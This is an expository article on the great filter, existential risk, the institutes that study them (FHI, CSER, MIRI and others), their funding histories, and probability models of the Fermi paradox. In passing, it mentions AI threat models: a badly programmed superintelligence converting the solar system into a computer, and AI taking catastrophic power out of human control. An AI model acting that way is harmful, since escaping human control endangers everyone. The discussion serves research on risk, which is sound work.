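# Setting Up a Research Institute on the Great Filter and Existential Risk

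## The great filter, existential risk and the institutes that study them

The great filter is the step, or set of steps, that stops almost all lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that visibly expands through space. The economist Robin Hanson first proposed the idea online in 1996. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The two subjects are connected because the filter may lie ahead of us, in which case something ends or halts nearly every civilisation that reaches our stage. Since the early 2000s a small group of institutes, most of them in England or the United States, has studied existential risk, and some of their researchers have also worked on the great filter. A new institute would start from their arguments and definitions, and its founders can learn from the earlier institutes' histories.

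### Hanson's argument

Behind the great filter stands an older puzzle, the Fermi paradox: the tension between the many places where life could arise and the absence of any sign of other civilisations. It takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised the question over lunch with colleagues in 1950. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, turned the puzzle into an argument about probability. He began with a best guess at the path from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe:

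1. a suitable star system, including organic chemicals
2. something that reproduces itself, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multi-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present position
9. an "explosion" of colonisation

Hanson did not offer the list as complete, and his argument still holds if biologists revise it. It does depend on the claim that some civilisations at stage eight would go on to stage nine if nothing stopped them. His reasons are mostly evolutionary. Life on Earth has spread into every niche it could reach, and only a few individuals need to try a new one, even if the rest are content to stay at home. He gave our descendants a better than one in a thousand chance of reaching explosive expansion within a million years. *Where Are They?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), estimates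 that self-replicating probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could settle every planet in our galaxy within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth in perhaps twenty million. Both periods are short compared with the billions of years that evolution from scratch takes.

Expansion on this scale should also be visible. Colonists might surround a star with solar collectors or take it apart for materials, and even a little nuclear waste dropped into a star would alter its spectrum. Astronomers see no such signs. Physical processes that don't involve life explain the behaviour of our solar system, nearby stars and other galaxies well. Hanson concluded that no civilisation has begun such an expansion near enough and early enough to have reached us by now.

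Let N be the number of sites where the path could begin, and let p₁, p₂ and so on be the chances of passing each step in turn. The expected number of expanding civilisations is then N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. An empty sky is hard to reconcile with an expected number much above one, so if N is very large, the product of the chances must be very small. At least one step must therefore be far harder than it looks.

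Hanson's technical appendix adds time and distance. Let F(t) be the probability, per unit volume of space, that an expansion has started there by time t after the Big Bang. A wave of colonists moving at nearly the speed of light from a distance of t light years needs t years to arrive, so it must have set out by T − t to be here by time T, which Hanson sets at a million years ago. Adding up thin spherical shells around us, each of volume 4πt² dt, gives the expected number of arrivals:

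∫₀ᵀ 4πt² F(T − t) dt

This number cannot be much more than one. If the chance of an expansion grows at a steady rate f, so that F(t) is roughly f × t, the condition becomes f × T × (average volume of space per star) ≲ 10⁻²². The chance that any given star has launched an expansion is therefore at most about one in 10²², where 10²² is roughly the number of stars in the visible universe.

### Why an easy past means a harder future

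The ceiling applies to the whole path, and humanity has already travelled part of it. The figures below assume 10²² stars and at most one expected expansion. The chances in the first column are invented for illustration.

| Chance that a star produces a civilisation like ours | Expected number of such civilisations | Highest chance that one of them goes on to expand visibly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10²² | 1 | no limit |
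| 1 in 10²⁰ | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 10 billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁶ |

If the past steps are ten times easier, the future steps must be ten times harder. In the first row, the whole filter lies in past evolution, so the empty sky is no cause for alarm. In the last, intelligent life is common and almost none of it gets any further. Bostrom therefore hopes that space probes will find Mars sterile. Life that had arisen there independently would suggest that the earliest steps are easy. The fossil of a vertebrate-like animal would be far worse news, because it would rule out most of the past steps as the filter.

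Hanson also showed how the whole 10²² might be explained. From the fossil record he estimated seven to nine hard steps, evolutionary transitions so improbable that each would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. He took nine and added two more steps, one for having the right star and planet and a final one at which humanity either expands or destroys itself. If each of these eleven steps cut the odds by a factor of a hundred, together they would account for the entire filter. Even this fairly comfortable division leaves humanity with a one per cent chance of expanding. But the division need not be even, and Hanson thought most of the filter probably lies in the evolution of life and intelligence.

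Bostrom argues that the emergence of intelligent life on Earth doesn't show that such life is common, since this evidence suffers from an observation selection effect. This bias arises because only places with observers in them can be observed. Whether intelligence is common or extremely rare, everyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it arose.

Other replies deny that advanced civilisations would expand, or that we would notice if they did. Perhaps they lose interest in growth, or agree to hide from us. Such an explanation has to apply to almost every civilisation, because a single expansionist one could fill the galaxy. Physical explanations are harder to dismiss. Hanson allowed that travel between stars might be effectively impossible, or that the universe might be much smaller than it looks, and either would shrink the filter that needs explaining. If travel is the obstacle,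 humanity might have good prospects of survival but little chance of ever leaving the solar system. The inference from "nobody has expanded" to "we are in danger" is therefore weaker than the inference from an empty sky to some kind of filter.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that, if it happened, would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most later work starts from this definition. He reached it by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal.

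Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, tightened the wording. The extinction must now be "premature", and the lost potential must be for "desirable" development. The first change deals with a problem that the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, raises against equating existential catastrophe with human extinction: humanity's extinction is inevitable sooner or later. The second makes the definition depend on a judgement of value, since people who disagree about which futures are desirable will disagree about which risks are existential. The 2013 paper also divides existential risk into four classes:

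- **Human extinction** before humanity reaches technological maturity, which means something close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible.
- **Permanent stagnation**, in which humanity survives but never reaches that level.
- **Flawed realisation**, in which humanity reaches it in a way that is dismal and beyond repair.
- **Subsequent ruination**, in which humanity reaches it with good prospects and later loses them for good.

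A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, whether or not humanity could recover. The category is wider than existential risk, and includes a severe pandemic or a world war after which civilisation could rebuild. A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes, illustrates the difference. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because only the second prevents all future generations from existing.

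A catastrophe from which a civilisation recovers cannot explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, and as Bostrom pointed out in a 2008 essay, a species there could have collapsed a thousand times and still reached us long ago. Such catastrophes are relevant to the great filter only if recovery might fail, for instance because the first industrial civilisation had used up the most accessible coal, oil and minerals.

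Not every extinction risk is a plausible filter. A filter would have to destroy virtually all advanced civilisations, whatever their circumstances, and some would escape asteroids and supervolcanoes by luck. Bostrom thinks a more likely candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that nearly always proves fatal. One of his 2002 examples of an existential risk is a badly programmed superintelligence that turns the whole solar system into a calculating device. That would be a catastrophe for its makers, but distant astronomers might notice engineering on that scale, so it would do little to explain why we see none. Conversely, a civilisation that flourished for ever around its own star would count towards the filter without having suffered any catastrophe.

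How much the filter should alter estimates of existential risk depends on whether it lies ahead of us. In a September 1996 message titled *Re: The Great Filter*, Hanson wrote that if it does, our chance of starting a wave of colonisation is about one in 10²⁰, and we should become "obsessively focused on finding and avoiding disaster scenarios". In 2002, however, Bostrom judged that little could yet be inferred from the argument about our prospects, since several past steps might be improbable enough to explain the silence. He put the chance of existential disaster at 25 per cent or more, an estimate that he acknowledged was subjective and that he based mainly on particular technologies. By 2013 he described 10 to 20 per cent for this century as typical among those who had examined the question.

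The researcher Carl Shulman raises a more awkward objection. If nearly all civilisations fail at some later step, many of them presumably recognised the danger and took precautions. The fact that we have adopted a plan is then evidence that the plan does not work, unless we came to it by a very unusual stroke of luck. The great filter entry on the EA Forum, the online forum of the effective altruism movement (which tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good), quotes this argument. It would apply fully to an institute that only spread awareness of the filter. Work on a specific danger, justified by direct evidence about that danger, is less exposed because the case for it does not rest on the filter.

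### The institutes

No standing institute appears to study only the great filter. Institutes with broader subjects have done the work, with the largest share done at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. At Cambridge, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. CSER launched the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in 2016, with £10 million for ten years. Oxford added the Global Priorities Institute in 2018 for academic research on how to do the most good.

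The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative brings together faculty and students. It launched in May 2020, according to the EA Forum's page on the initiative, and is part of the university's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), according to Founders Pledge's page on it. In Stockholm, the Institute for Futures Studies set up the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research to run from 2023 to 2025. Karim Jebari, who led the center, describes its work in the past tense on his institute page, except for a board game for policymakers that is still in development.

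The remaining three organisations in the group are American charities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute works on the dangers of advanced AI, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute analyses large-scale risks of many kinds. The Future of Life Institute also funds work at other institutions, some of which appear in its *2022 Grants* list. In the table, the year beside an active body is the year of the latest firm evidence that it was operating.

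| Body | Founding year | Place | Type of host | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2000 | Berkeley, California | None (independent charity) | AI safety | Active (2025) |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | Oxford | University faculty (philosophy) | Existential risk and humanity's long-term future | Closed 16 April 2024 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | 2011 | United States | None (independent charity) | Global catastrophic risk | Active (2024) |
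| CSER | 2012 | Cambridge | University institute | Existential risk | Active (2025) |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | United States | None (independent charity) | Risks from powerful technologies, chiefly AI | Active (2025) |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 2016 | Cambridge | University institute | AI and its effects on society | Active (2025); initial ten-year term due to end about 2026 |
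| Global Priorities Institute | 2018 | Oxford | University | How to do the most good | Closed end of July 2025 |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 2020 | Stanford, California | University research centre | Existential risk, with a strong teaching role | Active (2026 symposium) |
| Mimir Center | 2023 | Stockholm | Research institute | Long-term future of civilisation | Planned term ended 2025 |

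Even at FHI, the great filter was a minor topic. The institute's closing website lists about sixty key papers. Four of them, all under "Grand Futures", deal with the Fermi paradox or the rarity of intelligent life, while seventeen come under AI safety and AI governance. The subject is harder to find elsewhere. CSER concentrates on biological, environmental and AI risks, and the programme in CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* includes sessions on biodefence, the social effects of AI and public perception of strategic risks. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote at least three of the four FHI papers, later joined the Mimir Center, whose published research questions covered the management of outer space, social collapse and emulated minds, but not the great filter.

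## Making the case: what past proposals asked for

FHI and CSER, the two institutes with the best-recorded beginnings, won their first money to study powerful new technologies and what these might do to humanity. Their founders did not win it by promising to study the great filter. Anyone founding an institute on the filter therefore has no direct precedent and has to learn from proposals for the most similar institutes. Some of those succeeded, two failed although reviewers ranked them highly, and several never got as far as a budget.

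### How FHI found its donor

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty and had already come across James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and futurist. *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025) reports that Bostrom learned through the philosopher Julian Savulescu that Martin planned to fund research about the future at Oxford. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office, which deals with donors.

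Institute lore has a more colourful version, though there is little evidence for it. In this story, Oxford liked to seat its donors beside interesting academics at dinner, and Bostrom won Martin over by talking about existential risk and transhumanism, the movement to radically improve human bodies and lifespans through technology. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom can no longer remember which dinner happened when and says there was no single turning point. Ough repeats the story in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* but still labels it as lore, so the second telling adds no independent support.

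The details of the gift itself are more certain. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history, and a small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years. The money came through the James Martin 21st Century School, a new body uniting institutes from across the university. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, adds that Martin argued for FHI in person on his visits to Oxford. Martin believed that humanity faced a "make or break century". FHI had a clear place in his School because it looked for long-term issues that cut across the specific problems the other institutes worked on.

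Sandberg still finds it surprising that the institute started. He writes that academic funders prefer prestigious research that has a track record and a clear target and fits within one discipline, and FHI met none of these criteria. Martin did not insist on them. He had decided to fund research on the future before Bostrom approached the university, so Bostrom only needed to win a share of the money.

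In its first mission statement, on its website in October 2005, FHI aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". It promised to study how expected technologies might change human beings and the human condition, and did not mention extinction or existential risk. Six months later, in FHI's first progress report, Bostrom called the research agenda "opportunistic", meaning that staff would take up questions that they had some means of analysing and whose answers would most help humanity navigate its future.

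This broad remit suited FHI, which had to look for more money almost at once. Its first major project was the EU-funded ENHANCE (2006–2008), on the ethics of human enhancement, which it worked on with the neighbouring Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics. Sandberg recalls that the staff tried to produce what the grant required while protecting time for the questions that really interested them. An institute with the great filter in its name would have found it harder to justify its place in ENHANCE.

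### CSER's launch and its three-year wait

In the summer of 2011, Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn of Skype. *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price, 2013) recalls that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price was struck that someone who knew the industry so well took the danger seriously. In Cambridge, he introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, who had published *Our Final Century*, a book on catastrophic risk, in 2003. The three agreed to set up a centre.

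The University of Cambridge announced the plan on 25 November 2012. The announcement began with the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that an "ultra-intelligent machine" would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Price compared humanity's position after such an event with that of gorillas. He said people are driving gorillas to extinction by controlling the environment to suit themselves, not out of hostility. The announcement also listed biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as threats. Price did not claim to know how likely any of these disasters was. He said one reason to do the research was that nobody could yet make confident predictions about advanced AI.

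He also argued that serious researchers leave these risks alone because they sound like science fiction, and that this neglect adds to the danger if any of them is real. Cambridge could help, because an old and famous university could give the subject "prominence and academic respectability". The field was small. When Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, surveyed groups that worked on global catastrophic risks in general, the largest were FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), each with a budget of about $1.1 million a year.

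Some people interested in the subject doubted that respectability would help. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, said in *New x-risk organization at Cambridge University*, on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, that CSER's output would depend hugely on who ran it. He expected that without someone like Bostrom, it would be an ordinary department that drifted towards status and funding. Another commenter answered that status and funding often go to people who do real work, as in mathematics, and that Bostrom had acquired a lot of status himself.

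At the time of the announcement, CSER had no premises or long-term funding. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, FHI's academic manager, described the next nine months in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*. Price had approached FHI about raising money together, and in January 2013 the two groups applied to the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research. They called the project "A New Science of Existential Risk" and asked for five years of funding for CSER's first research programme. The economist Partha Dasgupta led the bid with Price, Rees and Bostrom. Stephen Hawking was among the scientists who joined CSER's advisory board.

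Meanwhile, a centre for research in the arts, social sciences and humanities at Cambridge agreed to act as host. Tallinn gave seed money for lectures, workshops, public outreach and grant applications. The money also bought part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time from FHI so he could manage the new centre for its first six to twelve months. If the European bid succeeded, he expected to hire a full research team the following spring.

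The bid passed the first two rounds and failed in the last. In a reply on his LessWrong version of the update, Ó hÉigeartaigh called the application a long shot because it had asked for "a lot of money" for a subject that was not a traditional discipline. Britain's Arts and Humanities Research Council had also turned down an application made that autumn, although reviewers ranked it highly. One reader thought it strange that the founders did not contribute their own money or time. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that they contributed both, but that Rees and Price were not rich enough to fund a research centre, and Tallinn was already supporting FHI, MIRI and others as well as CSER. He added that money from respected academic bodies would probably look more reputable than money from the centre's own organisers.

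Private donors funded CSER in the interim. CSER reported that two new sponsors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, would pay for another year of events, media work and applications. The first big research grant came from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, for a project that ran from October 2015 to September 2018. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* sets out the case for the project in a few paragraphs. It argues that new technologies might give very few people catastrophic power or, with AI, take that power out of human control altogether, and that such risks were hard to assess because they had "received little serious scientific attention". The team would begin with a rough model of what studying and managing these risks involves, put parts of it into practice, and improve it based on what worked and what failed.

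This promise was more modest than a new science and easier to check, because the funder could ask after three years which parts of the model the team had tried. The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, almost three years after the launch, according to CSER's *About us* page. CSER's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016) records that the centre had grown from one researcher to eight by August 2016. CSER later returned to the larger ambition. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes a CSER project that studies global risks as a class and treats the 2015 grant as its pilot.

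### Two more successes in 2015

In August 2015 the European Research Council, which had turned down the joint bid, awarded Bostrom €2 million for a much narrower proposal. According to Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), the team would look for something better than the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that society should avoid actions that might do serious harm, even when the evidence is incomplete. The Future of Humanity Institute quoted the abstract, whose stated aim was guidance that copes better with uncertainty about both facts and values. Other academics could recognise this as a problem in decision theory and judge the plan without first accepting existential risk as a field.

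Too much else had changed by 2015 to tell whether the narrower question made the difference. FHI had been working for almost ten years, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, had become a bestseller in 2014. According to Sandberg, a large rise in FHI's funding began with the book's success.

The year's other award went to a very broad proposal. In December, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) announced the grant for the ten-year Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Price and the computer scientist Zoubin Ghahramani were to lead it from Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Price, the new centre's director, said in *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI* that people had barely begun to consider what machine intelligence would bring. The Leverhulme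 Trust had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", so the proposal's breadth was an advantage, though breadth may have hurt the 2013 application.

### Ideas without a budget

The next group of proposals came from people who had identified a gap but had not yet asked anyone for a specific sum. Early in 2022 the Future Fund, a new philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held a competition for project ideas from the public. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, but the competition paid only for ideas. The Future Fund (2022) offered $5,000 for each one it liked enough to add to the list on its website, with a deadline of 7 March. Someone would still have had to carry out the winning projects. The fund collapsed before the end of the year.

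One entry, *Research institute focused on civilizational lock-in*, concerned the danger that certain values or social structures become permanent. This might happen through a worldwide totalitarian state, self-replicating colonies in space, or the dominance of a single set of values. Organisations already worked on human extinction, but the entry presented other events whose effects might last for millions of years as neglected, and called for an institute to study them. Its researchers would first ask whether such events are plausible, and then which deserve most concern. The institute would be modelled on FHI, CSER or the Global Priorities Institute, either inside a university or independent, with historians and social scientists alongside philosophers and mathematicians. The entry is one paragraph long and names no leader, budget or host. It is unclear whether anyone took the idea further.

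Guillaume Corlouer's *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* is far more ambitious. Alignment means making AI systems act in line with human interests, and Corlouer feared that research on it was growing too slowly. He wanted an institute with hundreds to thousands of researchers and engineers (FHI at its largest had around 40 staff) and as much computing power as the leading companies. High wages and freedom of research would draw talented people away from those companies, slowing the development of risky systems. Students would receive stipends comparable to the pay for a doctorate or a first job in industry, and the site would be safe from global catastrophes, with good housing, food and healthcare nearby.

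Corlouer described the site in more detail than the cost. He gave no sum and named no host, and the fate of this proposal is also unclear. An ordinary grant application, by contrast, gives figures that a funder can question, cut or agree to only in part. In 2017 the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which provides administrative help to researchers at other institutes, asked for $403,890 to support its core team and hire staff for one collaboration. It listed a possible expansion at a further $245,810 (BERI, 2017).

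Within days of FHI's closure in April 2024, Oliver Habryka published *Express interest in an "FHI of the West"*, a call for researchers, founders and funders who might join a successor housed at Lightcone Infrastructure. Habryka heads Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and owns a fully equipped campus in Berkeley. He argued that many of FHI's ideas had been taken up elsewhere, but that people no longer had a place to think about humanity's future in an open-ended way, working closely together and with practical support. He guessed that he could raise the money but was less sure that enough excellent researchers would come.

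A commenter who had spent time at FHI doubted that this was the right way to find out. For years FHI had been one of the few places where people could discuss such subjects seriously, but by 2024 there were several. The commenter suggested listing the ten to thirty people who might be able to set the intellectual standard, as Bostrom had, and trying to persuade at least one of them. Lightcone could then bring researchers together for a week or two at a time, then offer visiting fellowships of one to three months, and consider a permanent group only if those went well. Habryka replied that he had never intended to copy FHI, and that he had written when he did because the closure had caught people's attention. It is unclear whether an institute came of it.

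In the same discussion, the commenter imagined someone bringing a model of how aliens might build human-level AI to Constellation, a shared workplace in Berkeley for people working on AI safety. People there would chat about it over lunch for fifteen minutes and go back to work. At FHI, it might have led to three hours at a whiteboard and a draft paper. A person who worked at Constellation said the difference was mostly that few people there had been hired to study whatever they liked. They also thought Constellation might be the best place in the world to get a good answer to the question about aliens. On this account, work on subjects like the great filter lacks paid time for open-ended research, and an institute is one way to provide it.

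### The case for an institute on the great filter

There is no known proposal for an institute devoted to the great filter itself, although the 2022 competition entries may include one that has been overlooked. *Great Filter*, the EA Forum's entry on the subject, makes an argument that could support one. Where the filter lies should affect how much people spend on reducing existential risk, which risks they put first and which methods they trust. Research that helps locate it therefore has high information value, meaning that it could improve many later decisions. The entry distinguishes research into which events could be filters from research into how probable each candidate is.

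Some of the first kind needs no new observations. For example, the researcher Katja Grace ruled out any disaster that would destroy everyone in the observable universe at once, because humans are still here.

To see what the argument requires, suppose a funder puts the chance that the filter lies ahead at 20 per cent and can pay for only one of two programmes. The benefits below are invented numbers in arbitrary units.

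| Programme | Benefit if the filter is ahead (20%) | Benefit if it is behind (80%) | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching for unforeseen dangers from new technology | 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Work on known threats | 2 | 4 | 3.6 |

Without more research, the funder should choose the programme on known threats, which has an expected value of 3.6 units. If the funder could first learn for certain where the filter lies, it would pick the better programme in each case, and the expected value would rise to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 units. The information is therefore worth up to 1.6 units.

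Real research would leave some uncertainty. With these figures, the funder's choice changes only if the estimated chance of a future filter rises above about 27 per cent. A study that raised the estimate from 20 to 25 per cent would be interesting but worthless to this funder. The case for an institute therefore depends on whether its findings could be strong enough to change somebody's plans.

It also depends on whether anything can be done about a future filter. Carl Shulman's objection, that other civilisations presumably tried the obvious precautions and failed, implies that the 10 in the table is too high. If it falls to 2, the two programmes do equally well when the filter is ahead, so known threats remain the best choice whatever the research finds, and the information has no value. The EA Forum entry partly answers this objection. If a future filter were unbeatable, learning this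 could still change a decision, because it would be a reason to spend less on securing the long-term future and more on other good causes. But few donors would be eager to found an institute to learn that nothing can be done about a future filter.

A commenter in the LessWrong thread about CSER used similar reasoning to raise a different worry. If noticing the Fermi paradox did not save other species, any filter ahead of us may be so hard to spot that civilisations run into it without warning, even while looking for existential risks. An institute could then study every candidate on its list and still miss the actual filter.

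Another participant asked why the paradox should point to an unexpected filter rather than just a very difficult one. The commenter accepted that the paradox is evidence only that the filter is difficult, and that surprise is one easy way for it to be so. A third, more pessimistic reply suggested that if every intelligent species reasons in much the same way, perhaps no product of general intelligence will help, and humanity should rely on traits that are less likely to have evolved twice, such as its social and political behaviour.

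The commenter worried that Bostrom, already central to FHI, was also involved in CSER, and that the same few people would repeat the same mistakes, but did not conclude that the research was pointless. An institute could respond by hiring people who had formed their views independently. This might improve its chances of noticing an unfamiliar danger, though nobody can say by how much.

A more practical problem is that a donor who accepts the argument could give to existing fields instead of a new institute. The EA Forum entry says that the argument raises the value of astrobiology and of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, and both fields already have their own researchers. The institute's founders would have to name work that those fields leave undone, such as connecting their results to decisions about existential risk.

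### What the funded proposals had in common

| Proposal | Problem named | Reason for neglect | Host | Money sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI (2005) | Technology and humanity's long-term prospects | No discipline or track record (Sandberg's later account) | Oxford | Not public | Funded for three years |
| CSER's European bid (2013) | Existential risk from human activity | Sounds like science fiction (2012 announcement) | Cambridge | "A lot", for five years | Failed in the final round |
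| CSER's Templeton project (2015) | Extreme technological risk | Little serious scientific attention | Cambridge | Not public | Funded for three years |
| Bostrom's European grant (2015) | Decisions about speculative catastrophes | Existing principle handles uncertainty badly | Oxford | €2 million (awarded) | Funded |
| Leverhulme Centre (2015) | Long-term effects of AI | People had barely begun to consider them (Price, when the award was announced) | Cambridge and partners | Just over $15 million (awarded) | Funded for ten years |
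| Lock-in institute (2022) | Permanent values or social structures | Existing bodies study extinction | University or independent | None stated | Unclear |
| Corlouer's alignment institute | AI alignment | Research growing too slowly | None named | None stated | Unclear |
| "FHI of the West" (2024) | No home for open-ended research | FHI had closed | Lightcone | None stated | Unclear |

All the funded proposals in the table had a named academic leader and a university ready to employ the staff. They presented the problem as one about technology or decisions and did not mention the lack of evidence for alien life. In two cases the funder was already looking for something similar. Martin wanted research on the future, and the Leverhulme Trust had asked for bold ideas. A founder would do well to secure a leader, a host university and a sympathetic funder before asking for a large sum.

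CSER's European bid had eminent leaders, two famous universities and a problem rooted in technology, but it failed, so these strengths may not be enough. Its size may have counted against it, as Ó hÉigeartaigh thought, but the Leverhulme grant was also large. Timing explains the failure at least as well, since the successes of 2015 all came after *Superintelligence* had made the subject familiar.

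The cases are also far from independent. Bostrom or Price led every funded proposal, and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked on several, so their shared features may reflect the habits and contacts of a few people. There is also little evidence about failed proposals to compare them with. Rejected applications seldom become public, and the reasons for CSER's two failures are known mainly because its manager answered questions on a forum. The lock-in, alignment and Lightcone ideas lacked budgets because they were invitations to start something, and no funder is known to have refused them. No funder appears to have received a proposal about the great filter, so these cases don't show how one would respond.

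## What an institute could find out about the great filter

Most research on the great filter consists of probability models, which a few people can build with a computer and other scientists' data. Researchers use them to estimate how surprising it is that we see no other civilisations, how hard the steps that led to humans were, and how far a civilisation would spread. They also have to account for the fact that only survivors can collect the evidence, and they disagree about how.

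### How surprising is an empty galaxy?

The astronomer Frank Drake's equation estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy, by multiplying seven factors:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the share of stars with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets in each such system. f_l is the share of those planets that develop life, f_i the share of planets with life that develop intelligence, and f_c the share of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years for which they stay detectable.

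People who use the equation usually enter one best guess for each factor. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that this habit largely creates the puzzle. In its toy example, the chance of a civilisation at each star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, so their product is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then be expected to contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contained none would be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

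They then drew each factor at random from the range 0 to 0.2, multiplied the nine draws together, and repeated this many times. The galaxy came out empty 21.45 per cent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to empty it. The average is still 100 civilisations, but a minority of very crowded galaxies pulls it up, and the median is only about nine. A calculation that uses a single best guess for each factor misses the chance of an empty galaxy because it treats every factor as exactly known.

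For the real equation, Sandberg and colleagues first combined published estimates of each factor at random. The median N was 100, but 30 per cent of the results were below one, which would mean we are probably alone in the galaxy. They then replaced the published figures with their own judgement of what scientists know. By far the largest uncertainty is how often life begins. If it requires many molecular parts to come together by chance, each extra part multiplies the odds against it, and nobody knows how many are needed. They therefore gave the rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) around a generous median of one origin of life per habitable planet. The average N was now 27 million, but the median was 0.32.

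The next step was to take into account that nobody has detected an alien civilization. The table gives the chance that we are alone after adding each kind of evidence separately.

| Evidence added | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 59 light years | 57% | 42% |
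| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight, in a survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| No civilisation has ever settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Listening to nearby stars hardly changes the estimate. The absence of settlers changes it a great deal, provided that travel between stars is possible.

The calculation also suggests where the filter lies. Evidence that nobody is out there most changes the estimates that were already most uncertain. It lowers the median estimate of the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but that of a civilisation's lifetime by a factor of two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the filter is probably behind us and that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

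This is a strong reply to anyone confident that aliens should be common. The percentages are less secure, because they depend on how much uncertainty the researchers chose to put in. Making life ten orders of magnitude easier to start has little effect on them. But if biologists could narrow the uncertainty about past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude, the filter might no longer be more likely to lie behind us than ahead. Laboratory work on the origin of life could therefore matter more to this question than another survey of nearby stars.

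### Reading Earth's timetable

An institute could also use the geological record to estimate how hard the past steps were. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that intelligent life had taken a large part of the Sun's lifetime to appear. The evolution of life and the ageing of stars are different processes, so there is no obvious reason for their timescales to match. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a star's lifetime. In that case most planets never produce it, and the rare exceptions tend to produce it late. If it usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared early.

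His model assumes that evolution must pass n hard steps in order, and that each has a small constant chance per year, λ. The chance of completing them all within time T is then roughly

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

With six hard steps, doubling the available time multiplies the chance that they all happen by 64. On the few planets where all the steps happen, they fall at random within the available time. If there are n steps and the available time is T, the average gap between steps is T/(n + 1), and so is the average time left after the last one. A step that would normally take a trillion years leaves the same average gap as one that would take a hundred billion. The dates of the steps are therefore evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard each one was.

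*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates the number of hard steps, n, from the timing of life on Earth. It takes Earth's habitable period as about 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion remaining. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives 3.9 hard steps. Using the gap between Earth becoming habitable and the first life, about 0.4 billion years, gives 12.5. The paper suggests a middle estimate of at least six.

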